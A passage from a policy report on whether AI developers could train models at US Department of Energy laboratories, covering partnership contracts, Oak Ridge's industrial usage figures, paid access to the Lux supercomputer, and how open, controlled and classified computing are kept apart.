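| Government's licence to inventions | Free, worldwide, for government use | The same; in rare cases for research only | Can be limited to research |
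| US manufacturing | Required for products; services must start in the US or at the same time | A condition of exclusive US licences | Depends on the waiver |

### A small CRADA and a very large one

Most companies that do joint computing research with the laboratories need far less negotiation than this. High Performance Computing for Energy Innovation, a DOE programme that Livermore manages, matches manufacturers with laboratory scientists and supercomputers. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-Performance Computing for Energy Innovation Program* (2026) gives the terms of the programme's spring 2026 call.

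DOE pays up to $400,000 per project, all of it to the laboratory for computer time and staff. The company must contribute at least 20 per cent of the project's total cost, so a $400,000 award requires at least $100,000 from the company. In a first project, the company's entire share can be employees' time and other in-kind contributions. In a follow-on project, at least half of it must be cash. The parties sign a short version of the CRADA.

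A company first submits a two-page concept paper. If reviewers like it, the programme finds a laboratory partner, and the company and laboratory write a full proposal together. In 2026, companies had until 27 May to submit the concept paper and would learn the final result in October. Earlier projects used AI to find impurities in molten steel, modelled paper drying to save energy, and developed machine-learning tools to control plate glass production.

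The company has to publish a short summary of the project, and the programme expects the team to present non-proprietary results at workshops and conferences. Reviewers also look for benefits to a whole industry, so a proposal that would help only the applicant is unlikely to succeed. These conditions are reasonable for a steel maker that wants to understand one step of its process, but they would be awkward for an AI developer, whose training methods are among its most valuable secrets.

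The programme is also far too small for frontier training. A company that wants more than 10 million core-hours (hours on a single processor core), or the equivalent on graphics processors, must explain how it will get them. The call for proposals includes AI, but as a tool for manufacturing. It also invites proposals to reduce data centres' electricity and water use, but excludes new algorithms and computer hardware from that topic. The programme is good evidence that the laboratories can work with companies routinely, but it is little evidence of whether they could host a developer's main product.

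A much larger CRADA began in 1997, when chip makers led by Intel joined Livermore, Berkeley and Sandia to develop extreme-ultraviolet lithography. Lithography uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon, and shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. The laboratories had expertise in the necessary optics and light sources, and the chip makers wanted to turn that expertise into a manufacturing technology.

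By then, federal law entitled a CRADA partner to the option of an exclusive licence in an agreed field, so the chip makers could expect to control the commercial use of what they paid for. But they needed a toolmaker to build the lithography machines, and the leading toolmakers were foreign. This led to a dispute over whether foreign companies should benefit from research at American weapons laboratories. ASML, a Dutch company, eventually gained access and became the only company selling these machines. The most advanced AI chips now depend on the technology.

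The lithography partnership is the best precedent for a laboratory partnership of great commercial importance, and it shows that weapons laboratories can work with competing companies. It is a weaker precedent for AI training than it appears, because the chip makers came for knowledge they lacked. A frontier developer already knows how to train its models, and would come for security and perhaps electricity. The lithography partners also wanted the technology to reach a manufacturer that could sell it to all of them, whereas a developer would want to keep its weights to itself.

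### Delay and oversight

A CRADA needs DOE's approval as well as the laboratory's. Under the U.S. Code, DOE has 30 days to approve a contractor's proposed agreement, ask for changes or reject it. To speed up simple cases, DOE lets a contracting officer approve a general description of routine work in advance, and the laboratory can then start projects that fit it. For other CRADAs, the laboratory can ask for a preliminary decision within three business days and begin at its own risk. For an ACT agreement, the contracting officer aims to decide within 10 business days.

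These deadlines cover only the government's review of a complete proposal, and the parties can spend much longer negotiating it. The shortcuts would also be of little use for an unusual AI project. DOE forbids advance approval of classified work, and a laboratory can't start early on a CRADA if the partner is foreign-owned or uses foreign money. A frontier training run with special security and altered data terms would need individual review by DOE's lawyers.

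Oversight can also be hard after an agreement is signed. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, for example, developed a vanadium flow battery, a large battery that stores energy in liquid. *Technology transfer may be impacted by US Department of Energy requirements*, an account by the law firm Leydig, reports that a licensee passed the technology to a company that commercialised it in China, apparently violating the rules on American manufacturing. The case helped prompt the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine DOE's policy.

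According to Leydig, GAO found that DOE's newer conditions go further than the older law by covering non-exclusive licences and the use and sale of inventions outside the United States, although DOE can still grant exemptions. Stricter terms give DOE a better legal case when it discovers a violation. But DOE might never find out if a partner passed on a copy of a model's weights, which would be easier to hide than a battery factory.

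### The Genesis Mission's agreements with companies

The Genesis Mission has given these contracts a new use. Its executive order of November 2025 requires the Secretary of Energy to develop standard partnership arrangements, including CRADAs, user-facility partnerships, and agreements on sharing data and models. It also requires clear policies on ownership, licensing, trade secrets and the commercial use of inventions, including those from AI-directed experiments, but leaves the content of those policies to DOE.

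DOE has also signed memoranda of understanding with AI companies. These usually record what the parties hope to do together and leave payment and ownership to a later contract, so signing one is weak evidence that a company has agreed to put its model weights on a government computer.

Companies can also join DOE's Genesis Mission Consortium. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) reports that it had more than 340 members in July 2026, including 157 companies, 142 universities and 16 national laboratories. DOE's research funding also encourages partnerships. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that large teams applying for one $293 million round of Genesis funding had to include a company, and that companies outnumbered universities, laboratories and non-profit organisations among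 the participants in the first 278 awards.

On 8 October 2026, the White House announced that 11 companies had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the consortium. Wilkinson reports that Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. The other eight, which include Anthropic and Google, therefore account for about $700 million. The $2.4 billion is probably mostly the same money as the $2.5 billion in company support that an energy official cited for the whole programme.

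Microsoft's earlier commitment of $60 million, described by Burt, consists of $40 million in cloud computing and AI credits for researchers over three years, and $20 million in engineering and other help with using them. A supplier sets the price of its own credits, so they may cost it much less than a cash pledge of the same stated value. The companies are mostly supplying computing and models to government-backed scientists, whereas under the proposals to train frontier models at DOE sites, the government would supply land, machines or security to the companies.

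The amounts and general purpose of these contributions are public, but we can't tell from them who will own what the scientists make with the contributions. Suppose a company gives a laboratory a copy of its model, and the laboratory's chemists train it further on their experimental results. Under DOE's model CRADA, the original weights would be the company's proprietary information, while the new weights would be information generated by the project. If only laboratory staff did the training, the company would need the laboratory's agreement to mark the new weights as protected, and the protection would last five years at most.

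That would be a serious problem for the company. Further training of this kind usually changes a model only slightly, so anyone who got the adapted weights would have nearly everything of value in the original. The two sides could avoid this by agreeing in advance that the adapted model counts as the company's own, or that the laboratory will delete it when the project ends. The laboratory might object to either, since its taxpayer-funded experimental data would have helped improve the model.

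A company can avoid the dispute by keeping the weights on its own servers and giving scientists access over a network, which is how credits for AI tools normally work. The laboratory then never has a copy of the weights that it could publish or lose. But the scientists' questions and results go to the company, so the contract has to specify whether the company may store them or use them to train its next model.

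## What companies have run on the unclassified supercomputers

The contracts show what a company may do on a laboratory's computers, but not how often companies do it. The best evidence of that comes from Oak Ridge, whose computing centre publishes assessments of its own work. *High-Performance Computing Facility 2024 Operational Assessment* (Abraham, Abston and colleagues, 2025) counts the projects and hours on Frontier and on Summit, an older machine that the centre shut down in November 2024. It was still the newest assessment on the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Center Reports* page in July 2026, so the detailed figures here cover one laboratory in one year.

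### How Oak Ridge divides the time

Supercomputer centres measure use in node-hours. A node is one of the computers that make up a supercomputer. Frontier has 9,856 of them, each with four graphics processors (GPUs), so a job that fills the machine for an hour uses 9,856 node-hours. In 2024, jobs on Frontier used 72.5 million node-hours, or 87 per cent of what was available.

Three programmes allocate the time. INCITE, the competition for very large scientific projects, gets 60 per cent, and ALCC, which favours risky work related to DOE's energy mission, gets 30 per cent. The centre's management awards the last 10 per cent, known as director's discretionary time, to let newcomers test their software, to prepare teams for the two competitions, and to support partnerships, including those with companies. A discretionary award on Frontier averaged about 28,800 node-hours in 2024 and usually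 lasted a year or less.

These shares add up to 100 per cent, so Oak Ridge reserved none of Frontier for paying customers, and a paying company had to use time the scientists left free.

The centre also favours some users over others in the queue. DOE wants Frontier to run jobs too big for ordinary computers, so the centre gives priority to any job that needs at least a fifth of the nodes. Such jobs used 58 per cent of the node-hours in 2024, against a target of 35 per cent. This priority would suit an AI developer, whose training job would be very large, but the centre can change its priorities during the year. INCITE projects were using their time a little too slowly in 2024, so from October the centre stopped penalising many of those that had already used up their allocations. That was a sensible way to deliver the promised hours to science, but a company that had paid for time would have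 faced more competition in the queue because of a problem unrelated to its contract.

### How much of the time goes to companies

Oak Ridge had 38 company projects under way in 2024, 27 of them new. One ran on Crusher, a smaller system, and the rest ran on the two large machines.

| | Frontier | Summit |
|---|---|---|
| Company projects | 27 | 10 |
| Share of all projects | 7% | 9% |
| Node-hours used by companies | 8.38 million | 3.83 million |
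| Share of all node-hours | 13% | 18% |

Companies used about 14 per cent of the time on the two machines combined. The Frontier share may be slightly too high, because it would be about 12 per cent if calculated from the total that Abraham and colleagues give elsewhere for the three programmes. Either way, the average company project used more time than the average project overall.

The 8.38 million node-hours equal about five weeks of running all of Frontier. The 27 projects shared this time, and their jobs ran alongside those of many other users.

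There is less information about other years. Slides from the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (2025) list 175 industrial projects over five years, an average of 35 a year, so 2024 was a fairly ordinary year. According to the same slides, 10 per cent of the centre's users come from industry, 50 per cent from universities and 40 per cent from federal institutions.

### Free, confidential and paid work

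Almost all of this company time was free or subsidised. INCITE provided 65 per cent of the Frontier hours that Oak Ridge allocated to industrial projects in 2024, ALCC provided 30 per cent and the discretionary programme provided 5 per cent. All the companies' time on Summit came through SummitPLUS, a competition that the centre created when it decided to keep the machine running for an extra year.

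Some of the largest company projects may have used DOE's patent waivers for INCITE and ALCC to keep most of their results confidential. Others were clearly more open, since three of the six new industrial INCITE awards in 2024 went to teams that included universities or laboratories.

Oak Ridge could probably count its confidential projects easily, because an export control officer reviews every project before it starts and puts it in one of three security categories. Any project with proprietary input or output belongs in the second or third. But the assessment's section on industry does not divide the 38 projects by category or give a figure for the time companies bought under the proprietary user agreement, which is the arrangement closest to what an AI developer would need.

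The other figures do give a rough upper limit on paid, confidential work. The three programmes used 69.0 million of Frontier's 72.5 million node-hours, which leaves 3.5 million for everything else, including projects by the centre's staff and its vendors. In the list of discretionary projects, those led by recognisable companies used about 236,000 node-hours. If all these hours had been paid, confidential work, they would have made up about 5 per cent of Frontier's use. The true share must be lower and could be zero.

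The Oak Ridge record is good evidence that companies find the machines useful and can work under the laboratory's rules, but we don't know how many have tried entrusting it with their most valuable secrets, so the record is weak evidence of that kind of trust. The figures also don't show how much companies use the machines at Argonne and Berkeley, which have their own users and assessments.

### Engines, turbines and batteries

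Most of the companies on the list make physical products and use the computers to simulate them. GE Aerospace has used Frontier to study an open fan engine, a jet engine whose large fan has no casing. According to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, the company hopes the design will use at least 20 per cent less fuel than the most efficient engines flying today. The air around exposed blades is turbulent and noisy, and GE simulated it at the scale of a real engine. A headline listed in the facility's *2023 OLCF Operational Assessment* describes the work as one of the world's largest supercomputer simulations.

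GE also let the laboratory show an image of the turbulent air near the tip of a blade. This is a typical compromise in industrial research, because the image shows what the supercomputer can do and a competitor would struggle to copy the engine from it. An AI developer could publish a similar summary of a training run, but it would benefit less from the compromise, because anyone who stole the weights would have the finished product, while someone who stole a simulation would still have to build the engine.

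The discretionary and SummitPLUS projects better show the range of company work. The table below lists some, with the latest award and the recorded use from Abraham and colleagues.

| Company | Purpose | Machine | Node-hours awarded | Node-hours used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | Gas turbines that burn hydrogen | Summit | 247,400 | 2,652,052 |
| GE Vernova | Cooling of gas turbines | Frontier | 20,000 | 54,612 |
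| Pratt & Whitney | Combustion in aircraft engines | Frontier | 20,000 | 40,629 |
| Whisper Aero | Electric aircraft | Summit | 100,000 | 28,800 |
| Nissan | Battery materials | Summit | 100,000 | 23,304 |
| Vayuh | AI for weather forecasting | Frontier | 20,000 | 17,174 |
| Atomic Canyon | AI for searching nuclear documents | Frontier | 20,000 | 4,633 |
| FM | Simulation of large fires | Frontier | 20,000 | 157 |
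| Lockheed Martin | Airflow into engines in a crosswind | Frontier | 50,000 | 0 |

GE Vernova, the energy business that GE spun off in April 2024, ran a project on Summit that used more than ten times the computing time it was awarded. That project accounts for roughly two-thirds of all the time companies used on the machine. Oak Ridge lets projects run past their allocations, normally with a penalty, so a patient user can get a lot of extra time when the machine would otherwise be idle. This works very well for a company whose simulations can wait, but it would be a poor basis for planning a training run that has to finish by a certain date.

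The total for "industry" therefore depends heavily on a few large users. On Frontier, companies in the discretionary list used only about 3 per cent of all company time, so a small group of INCITE and ALCC projects used nearly all the rest.

Lockheed Martin leads a team from the public and private sectors that is testing how well current software predicts the flow of air into an engine. The team will share its results through a professional society, so this is open research by a defence company, not classified work. Two other newcomers also had awards on Frontier but no recorded use, probably because their projects had just begun. XTI Aerospace wanted to develop a business aircraft that takes off vertically, and IonQ, which builds quantum computers, wanted to emulate one on ordinary chips.

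It is harder to find out what the companies gained. The assessment describes most of the 2024 awards by their purpose because many had only just started. In one completed case, RTX decided to tighten its production standards after an Oak Ridge scientist simulated a titanium alloy for it on Summit.

### Why some companies stayed away

Three companies came back to Oak Ridge after a long break. Pratt & Whitney and the insurer FM returned in 2024 with discretionary awards. Boeing returned in 2023 as part of an aerospace team, and in 2024 it won its first INCITE award since 2012.

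Abraham and colleagues explain that all three had paused their use of the centre while they took "a measured approach to adopting GPUs". Oak Ridge began to rely on GPUs with Titan, a supercomputer that entered service in 2013. A company whose engineering software was written for ordinary processors has to rewrite much of it to make good use of a GPU machine, then check that the new version gives the same answers. FM's project on Frontier consists largely of this work, which may be why it had used so little of its computing time.

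This is the laboratory's explanation, and the companies might have given others. It also covers only firms that had already used the centre, so the figures leave out any company that never applied because it disliked the contract or feared exposing its secrets. Still, the three cases suggest that software is the main difficulty for many engineering firms.

An AI developer would have less trouble here, because it already trains its models on GPUs or similar chips. It would still have to adapt its code to the laboratory's chips.

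### Companies that trained AI models

A few companies have used Oak Ridge's machines to develop AI. The clearest case is Atomic Canyon, a start-up that set out to train a model on millions of documents in the database of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear plants. The model helps people search the documents, and the company hopes this will speed up the paperwork for nuclear plants.

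Atomic Canyon used 4,633 node-hours, which is less than half an hour of work for all of Frontier. Vayuh, which worked towards a general AI model for weather forecasting, used 17,174 node-hours, or less than two hours of the entire machine. A small company called Microsurgeonbot used about 65,000 node-hours on Frontier and 132,000 on Summit. Its project titles describe autonomous software for running simulations but do not show how much of the time went into training a model.

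Larger AI projects have run at Oak Ridge, but researchers at public institutions led them. The laboratory's own model for weather and climate used 1.9 million node-hours on Frontier, or about eight days of the full machine. A team at the University of Montreal used 1.1 million node-hours on Summit for models that combine several types of data, such as text and images. Each project used several times the node-hours in its latest award.

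The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit, comes closest to a developer of general language models. It had an allocation of 20,000 node-hours on Frontier for the second version of its OLMo model, but had used none of them by the end of 2024. The institute also publishes its models' weights, so it would have little need for a secure place to train them.

No leading commercial AI developer appears among the discretionary projects. Companies have shown that they can train small, specialised models at Oak Ridge, but their work provides very little evidence about a frontier training run, which would be much larger and would produce weights that the owner would badly want to protect.

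### Lux and the sale of half a supercomputer

A large share of Oak Ridge's Lux supercomputer is reserved for paying customers. Lux has more than 4,000 AMD GPUs in over 500 nodes and the same security controls as Frontier. The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026) reports that it opened to scientists on 16 November 2026, the day it entered the ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. It was originally scheduled for early 2026, according to MeriTalk.

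The government normally buys a supercomputer from its manufacturer and gives scientists time on it. DOE is still doing this for Discovery, the larger machine it announced together with Lux and expects in 2028. For Lux, AMD is investing alongside DOE. DOE put the public and private investment at more than $1 billion, but that figure covers both machines, so it doesn't show how much AMD contributed to Lux.

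The form of AMD's contribution is also unclear. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, understands that AMD will buy time on Lux from the laboratory on some sort of cost-recovery basis. If he is right, part of the "co-investment" may be a promise to buy that time. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026) describes AMD as supplying a share of the funding and nearly all the main components.

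Lux can provide 3.5 million node-hours a year. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility dedicates half to the Genesis Mission and offers the other half for proprietary use at the standard rate for DOE user facilities. A paid project can start in any month and last from six months to five years. The customer must buy at least 175,000 node-hours for each six-month period and can use them in small jobs or in jobs that fill nearly the whole machine.

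That minimum is about six times the average discretionary award on Frontier, and each Lux node has eight newer chips, compared with four older ones in a Frontier node. The centre says a customer could use it, for example, to run about 40 nodes continuously for six months, or to run jobs on 400 nodes (3,200 GPUs) for a total of 18 days over the same period.

The paid half comes to 875,000 node-hours every six months, enough for only five customers who each buy the minimum. AMD will use some of this time for its own development and testing, and a single AI developer could easily want the full 875,000 node-hours.

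For such a developer, Lux has some advantages over Frontier. The centre invites companies to bring AI work, sells time in large amounts, and will commit for up to five years. The developer doesn't have to persuade scientific reviewers that its product deserves public support. But buying node-hours is different from reserving the machine for particular dates. The Genesis projects are entitled to half of Lux, and a job that needed most of the GPUs for weeks would keep them waiting. The centre's second example, with its 18 days spread over half a year, suggests that it expects customers to take turns.

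The laboratory also markets Lux as a better deal than its competitors offer, claiming that no other system gives access to GPUs on this scale without a long-term, reserved commitment. A cloud company might reply that six months and 175,000 node-hours is also a large commitment. But it couldn't object under DOE's rule against competing with private business, because this kind of use is exempt.

AMD's position is also unusual because it supplied the chips, helped pay for the machine, and will use it as a tenant. It will also offer part of the paid time to new partners and help them get the best performance from their software. The Vanguard USA goes further, citing the laboratory as saying that the half not used for Genesis "will be available to AMD". But the centre invites interested partners to contact it directly, so it is uncertain how much of the paid half Oak Ridge will sell itself and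 how much will go through AMD.

In the proprietary user agreement, only the laboratory and the government promise confidentiality. A developer would therefore want to know before signing whether AMD's engineers would also help tune its training code. If so, it would need a confidentiality promise from AMD as well, because AMD sells chips to many AI companies, some of which could be the developer's rivals.

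The arrangement has little track record so far. The projects that AMD named when Lux opened all belong to the Genesis Mission and use the free half. One is an AI system for designing fusion power plants, another produces custom models for materials and manufacturing, and the third forecasts river flow and water temperature in the Tennessee Valley. AMD is the only user that Oak Ridge has named for the paid half.

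## How open, controlled and classified computing are kept apart

Lux and Frontier share a set of security controls called DOE Moderate. The word "moderate" comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for federal computers. Under these standards, an agency rates a system "low" if stealing, altering or blocking its information would do the agency limited harm, "moderate" if the harm would be serious, and "high" if it would be severe or catastrophic. Higher ratings require more controls. All three ratings are for unclassified systems, and classified ones have their own rules.

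The grades depend on the damage from a loss, not on the strength of the attacker. NIST's guidance lists problems that its standard sets of controls don't specifically address. These include insiders and "advanced persistent threats", which are skilled attackers, often working for a state, who stay hidden in a network for a long time. A computing centre can add its own defences against both, but a "moderate" grade doesn't guarantee that a system will keep out a foreign intelligence service.

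### Getting an account on Frontier

The Frontier supercomputer may hold sensitive, proprietary and export-controlled data, according to the security chapter of the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's 2024 assessment. US law limits sharing export-controlled data with foreigners. The facility's *OLCF Policy Guides* forbid classified information, other protected nuclear information and any work on designing weapons of mass destruction.

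Other open laboratories have similar bans. Berkeley Lab requires anyone who comes across classified information to stop work immediately and report it, because it considers that the mere presence of such information changes the security position of the whole laboratory. Under American law, information about the design of nuclear weapons can be Restricted Data even if a private person worked it out. An AI developer could therefore break such a ban by accident if a model produced this information during a test on an open machine.

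The export control officer reviews a project and puts it in category 1 if it is open research with nothing proprietary or sensitive. Category 2 covers proprietary work and most export-controlled work. Category 3 adds health records, personally identifiable information and anything under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the export rules for military technology. The leader of a category 2 or 3 project must join a call with a security officer about the risks before the centre activates the project.

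A commercial training run would be at least category 2, and probably category 3 because of the personal information in web text.

Each user then goes through separate checks. The project's leader must approve them, and their institution must have signed a user agreement. The laboratory screens American citizens and permanent residents against lists of restricted people and institutions. If it finds a match, the export control officer investigates with the laboratory's counterintelligence office. Everyone else needs individual approval through the laboratory's access system for foreign nationals. Finally, a notary or a registrar chosen by the centre verifies the user's identity, and the centre activates a token that generates one-time codes. The user logs in over the internet with a code and a PIN.

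These checks make it hard to get an account under a false name. They are much less useful for judging whether a user is trustworthy, because nobody investigates a user's debts or foreign contacts as they would for a security clearance. A spy with a real university post and a plausible project might pass.

The centre refuses all nationals of a few countries. Its policy guide lists Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria, while the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *PI Agreement* (2024), which project leaders sign, lists the same countries except Sudan. Neither list includes China or Russia, so scientists from those countries may get accounts if they pass the individual review. The Department of Energy requires this review to consider risk, and requires laboratories to track foreign nationals' access. The rules can also change at short notice. Berkeley Lab (2026) reports that the department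 changed the timing of some approvals in late 2025.

Open science depends on foreign collaborators, so these centres have good reason to admit them. But an AI developer's foreign employees would also need approval before working on their company's model.

### Keeping projects apart

Frontier relies heavily on file permissions to keep one project's data from another's users. Every directory has separate settings for its owner, the owner's project and everyone else. Each member of a project has a private working area, and the project has a shared one. There is also a "World Work" area, which every user of the system can read. OLCF's rules for sensitive data forbid files that everyone can read, and the centre's software enforces the permissions wherever a project may store export-controlled data. Without such enforcement, a user who copied a model's weights into World Work by mistake could expose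 them to every user of Frontier.

The centre's security team also watches for suspicious activity. In 2024 it tracked 21 events more serious than routine outside scanning and probing, and found that none had led to a break-in. In its risk register, the centre rates a cyber security failure as unlikely but very damaging.

A supercomputer is harder to patch quickly than an office network. When a serious software flaw is published, a company can often install the fix within hours. At Oak Ridge, a fix may force the centre and its users to rebuild scientific programs and check that they still give correct answers. For the same reason, the centre can't easily restrict the machine to a list of approved programs. An attacker may therefore have more time to use a newly discovered flaw.

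The security team has also built a tool that spot-checks storage for signs of a break-in and for unwanted material in AI datasets. The team plans to scan the language models that users bring to the centre too. These scans should help protect the centre against malicious files, but they give the developer of a secret model another reason to ask who will look at the weights.

### Who checks the controls

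Every federal computer system needs an "authority to operate", which a government official grants after reviewing its security plan. When the centre wrote its 2024 assessment in April 2025, the DOE official responsible for Oak Ridge had recently retired. The official's successor had granted only an interim authority while DOE assessed the laboratory's policies, and the centre expected a longer one by the end of 2025. The interim authority looks like a result of the staff change rather than a sign of a security problem.

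DOE's Office of Enterprise Assessments also oversees the laboratories independently and enforces security rules, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Year-End Report* (2025). Part of the office specialises in cyber security, and its handbook, the U.S. Department of Energy's *EA-60 Assessment Process Guide* (2025), provides for both on-site and remote assessments.

The laboratories do some of the checking themselves. For example, Berkeley Lab's published documents on its authority to operate include a self-assessment against NIST's standards. Such documents are good evidence that a laboratory has a security process, but weaker evidence that the process would stop a determined thief.

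The level of protection also varies between DOE laboratories. The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), a DOE energy laboratory in Colorado, protects its supercomputers only to the "low" standard, according to its *Data Security Policy*. NERSC, the Berkeley centre, controls access to data mainly through file permissions and passwords. Argonne requires a passcode token, and the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *IT Access Agreement for ALCF Addendum* (2026) makes project leaders responsible for maintaining their users' foreign national approvals.

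Even Oak Ridge lets people use some smaller systems, meant for less sensitive work, with only a password. According to LCLS Users, a guide for scientists at a DOE X-ray laser, Oak Ridge keeps these systems' networks, storage and logins separate from Frontier's.

### Dividing one machine with CITADEL

Oak Ridge developed a stricter form of Moderate because of the doctors' notes in veterans' health records. The Department of Veterans Affairs wanted to use the laboratory's computers to study the records of volunteers in its Million Veteran Program. Software can remove names and addresses from a record's fixed fields, but it can't reliably find every identifying detail in free-form notes. The notes therefore had to stay in a protected environment, and researchers couldn't move them to Summit, then the laboratory's largest computer.

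The solution was CITADEL, a set of technical controls and procedures. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *NCCS Introduces CITADEL Security Framework* (2021) announced it for both Summit and the future Frontier. Researchers have since used it on Summit to analyse the veterans' records, which come from what the facility describes as the world's largest biobank linked to electronic health records. Projects inside CITADEL may also use data under ITAR and personally identifiable information, which the centre generally bans. The exception for personal information would matter to most developers of language models.

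CITADEL lets protected and ordinary jobs use the same processors at different times. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Scalable Protected Infrastructure (SPI)* explains how this works on Frontier:

1. Each user gets a new username for every protected project. Someone with three such projects has three usernames and three home directories, so access to one project doesn't give access to another.
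2. The user connects to special login computers, which normally accept connections only from internet addresses that the centre has approved. Neither these computers nor the processors running protected jobs can reach the internet.
3. Data enter through separate transfer computers and go into Arx, an encrypted file system that only the protected side can see.
4. The user submits a job to a special queue. The centre reboots the nodes chosen for the job and loads a version of the system that can open only Arx and restricts the nodes' connections.
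5. When the job ends, the nodes reboot again before they return to ordinary work.

The reboots cause a short delay, but they clear the nodes' working memory and replace the software that the previous user left running. Ordinary users' part of the machine has no connection to Arx, the separate file system that holds the protected files, so they can't copy those files even if the permissions are set wrongly.

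Researchers often need software from the internet. If a CITADEL project can't manage with software that its members transfer in advance, the centre can give it a partner project on the ordinary side of Frontier. People can build software there in a directory that CITADEL's users can read but not change, so programs can enter the protected side by this route without letting data out.

A "red team" of security professionals tested the system by acting as attackers, and an outside organisation accredited it. The laboratory also keeps different sponsors' data apart, such as records from Veterans Affairs and those from the agency that runs Medicare.

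CITADEL would suit some parts of AI training. Rebooting at the start and end of a long job adds little time, and training doesn't need the internet once the data and code are in place. Many developers would still have to change their software, because it downloads packages or reports its progress to outside services. They would also have to save their checkpoints on Arx instead of Frontier's main file system, so they would need to know whether Arx was large and fast enough.

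A developer with no health records could still have a case for using CITADEL. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Glossary* says that the "Enhanced" category, which uses CITADEL, can include data under strict confidentiality agreements. The facility also plans to add "Moderate-Enhanced" controls that would allow health records and ITAR data on Lux. The similar list of permitted data suggests that these controls will be a version of CITADEL, though some details may differ.

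CITADEL should protect data well against other users snooping on the same machine, and should also help against thieves with stolen passwords. It offers less protection against the people who run the machine, because they still have to administer the nodes and the storage. Rebooting also doesn't necessarily remove malicious code hidden in a chip's firmware, an attack that would be difficult for a criminal but might not be for a major state.

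### Behind the classified boundary

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a weapons laboratory, divides its unclassified computing into a collaboration zone and a smaller restricted zone, which share storage. Its classified machines are in a separate facility with no physical connection to the unclassified one.

Users can reach most of the collaboration zone from the public internet, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Access Prerequisites*. To reach the restricted zone, they need the laboratory's private network or an equivalent one at Los Alamos or Sandia. They can reach the classified machines only from particular networks. Lawrence Livermore's *Bulletin 468* opened the collaboration zone to foreign nationals, including those from countries that DOE considers sensitive, but the notice is old and the rules may have changed.

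Classified computing is also divided. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *New Account Setup* places El Capitan in the main classified facility, but describes another network, iSNSI, for "secret national security information". In American law, national security information is classified material other than nuclear secrets. This separation lets someone work on a secret intelligence problem, for example, without access to warhead designs. If the government wanted to classify a company's AI model, a network like iSNSI might suit it better than El Capitan.

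Livermore's staff usually need a Q clearance to work on a machine like El Capitan. Q is the higher of DOE's two clearance levels and gives access to the most sensitive nuclear information. A Livermore job advertisement says that applicants must be American citizens and pass a federal background investigation, and that the laboratory can test them for drugs at any time. Berkeley Lab's *Requirements and Policies Manual* also requires people with clearances to submit to credit and financial reporting, tell the security office about all foreign travel, attend regular briefings and accept criminal liability if they disclose classified information.

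To read classified information, a user needs both a clearance and a "need to know", meaning that their job requires the particular information. A cleared engineer who works on one warhead has no automatic right to files about another. AI developers would benefit from adopting the same rule, since a company can easily let far more employees copy its model weights than need to.

Weapons scientists at three laboratories have to share the classified machines, so NNSA links its sites through a classified network. Lawrence Livermore is the main data centre for a new shared computing environment on that network (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026). Sharing makes the machines more useful, but it may also let a dishonest employee at one site reach information held at another.

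Computers isolated from the internet still need new software and data, which staff often carry in on disks or drives. A drive can also take out secrets or bring in malicious code, as happened when Stuxnet reached machines in Iran's nuclear programme that had no internet connection. Classified sites therefore control who may use removable media and which computers will accept them, and DOE requires laboratories to track the most sensitive items individually.

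Taking information out is harder still. Staff normally have to treat a file from a classified machine as classified until a qualified reviewer decides otherwise. A reviewer can read a scientific paper, but can't inspect a trillion model weights and confirm that they contain no classified information. A company that trained its model on a classified machine would want the government to agree beforehand on a different test, probably proof that no classified data was ever accessible to the training run.

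A federal official must authorise a classified system, as at Oak Ridge, and DOE's inspectors can examine it. The public learns less about what the inspectors find, because the full reports may be classified.

### How a machine moves from open to classified work

New computers at the weapons laboratories often begin with unclassified work. During this period, outside scientists can use a very powerful machine, and the laboratory can find faults before secrecy complicates the work. The manufacturer's engineers can also help more easily because they don't yet need a clearance.

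El Capitan followed this pattern. Its move to the classified facility only began in March 2025, the month that Livermore Vine had given for full classified use. In a slide presentation, *El Capitan Systems LC User Meeting*, England, Tomaschke and Futral (2025) told users that the machine would start moving on 17 March and that its file system would "start clean". Users had to copy any data they had left on it elsewhere or lose them.

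The laboratory then planned to have a few friendly users check that the machine still worked, and to adapt programs from the three weapons laboratories. Other scientists would get time to explore the machine, with "no promises" about production time. Regular production was not due until September, about six months after the move began.

Researchers doing open work could use the smaller Tuolumne, which in March 2025 normally limited jobs to 256 nodes and 12 hours, although users could ask for more. A scientist who had used a large part of El Capitan could continue the work there, but perhaps not at the same scale.

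Los Alamos used Venado for open science for about a year after it opened in April 2024. The laboratory then moved it to a classified network, where it now runs finished models from OpenAI. In Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025), Mark Chadwick, a senior manager, said that the laboratory had always planned the move, but that rapid progress in AI had made it happen quickly.

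When a laboratory moves a machine to classified work, users lose their old files, and colleagues without clearances can no longer log in. Software can't simply download the components it needs, and results may need a security review before anyone publishes them. The laboratory is also unlikely to bring the machine back, because it would have to clean or destroy every part that might still hold classified data.

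The timing of an AI project would therefore matter. A developer could train a model on a new machine during its open period, but the weights would be protected only as well as an unclassified system allows. If the developer waited for the classified period, its uncleared staff couldn't work on the model. Neither plan would fit the months in between, when the machine is changing networks and nobody can promise regular time on it.

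### Mission and Vision

Los Alamos plans to divide classified and unclassified work between two new computers. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Mission would run only classified work and replace the older Crossroads. Vision would succeed Venado as a machine for unclassified research in fields such as materials, nuclear energy and medicine. Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build both with the same family of Nvidia chips, and the laboratory expects them to have similar AI capabilities.

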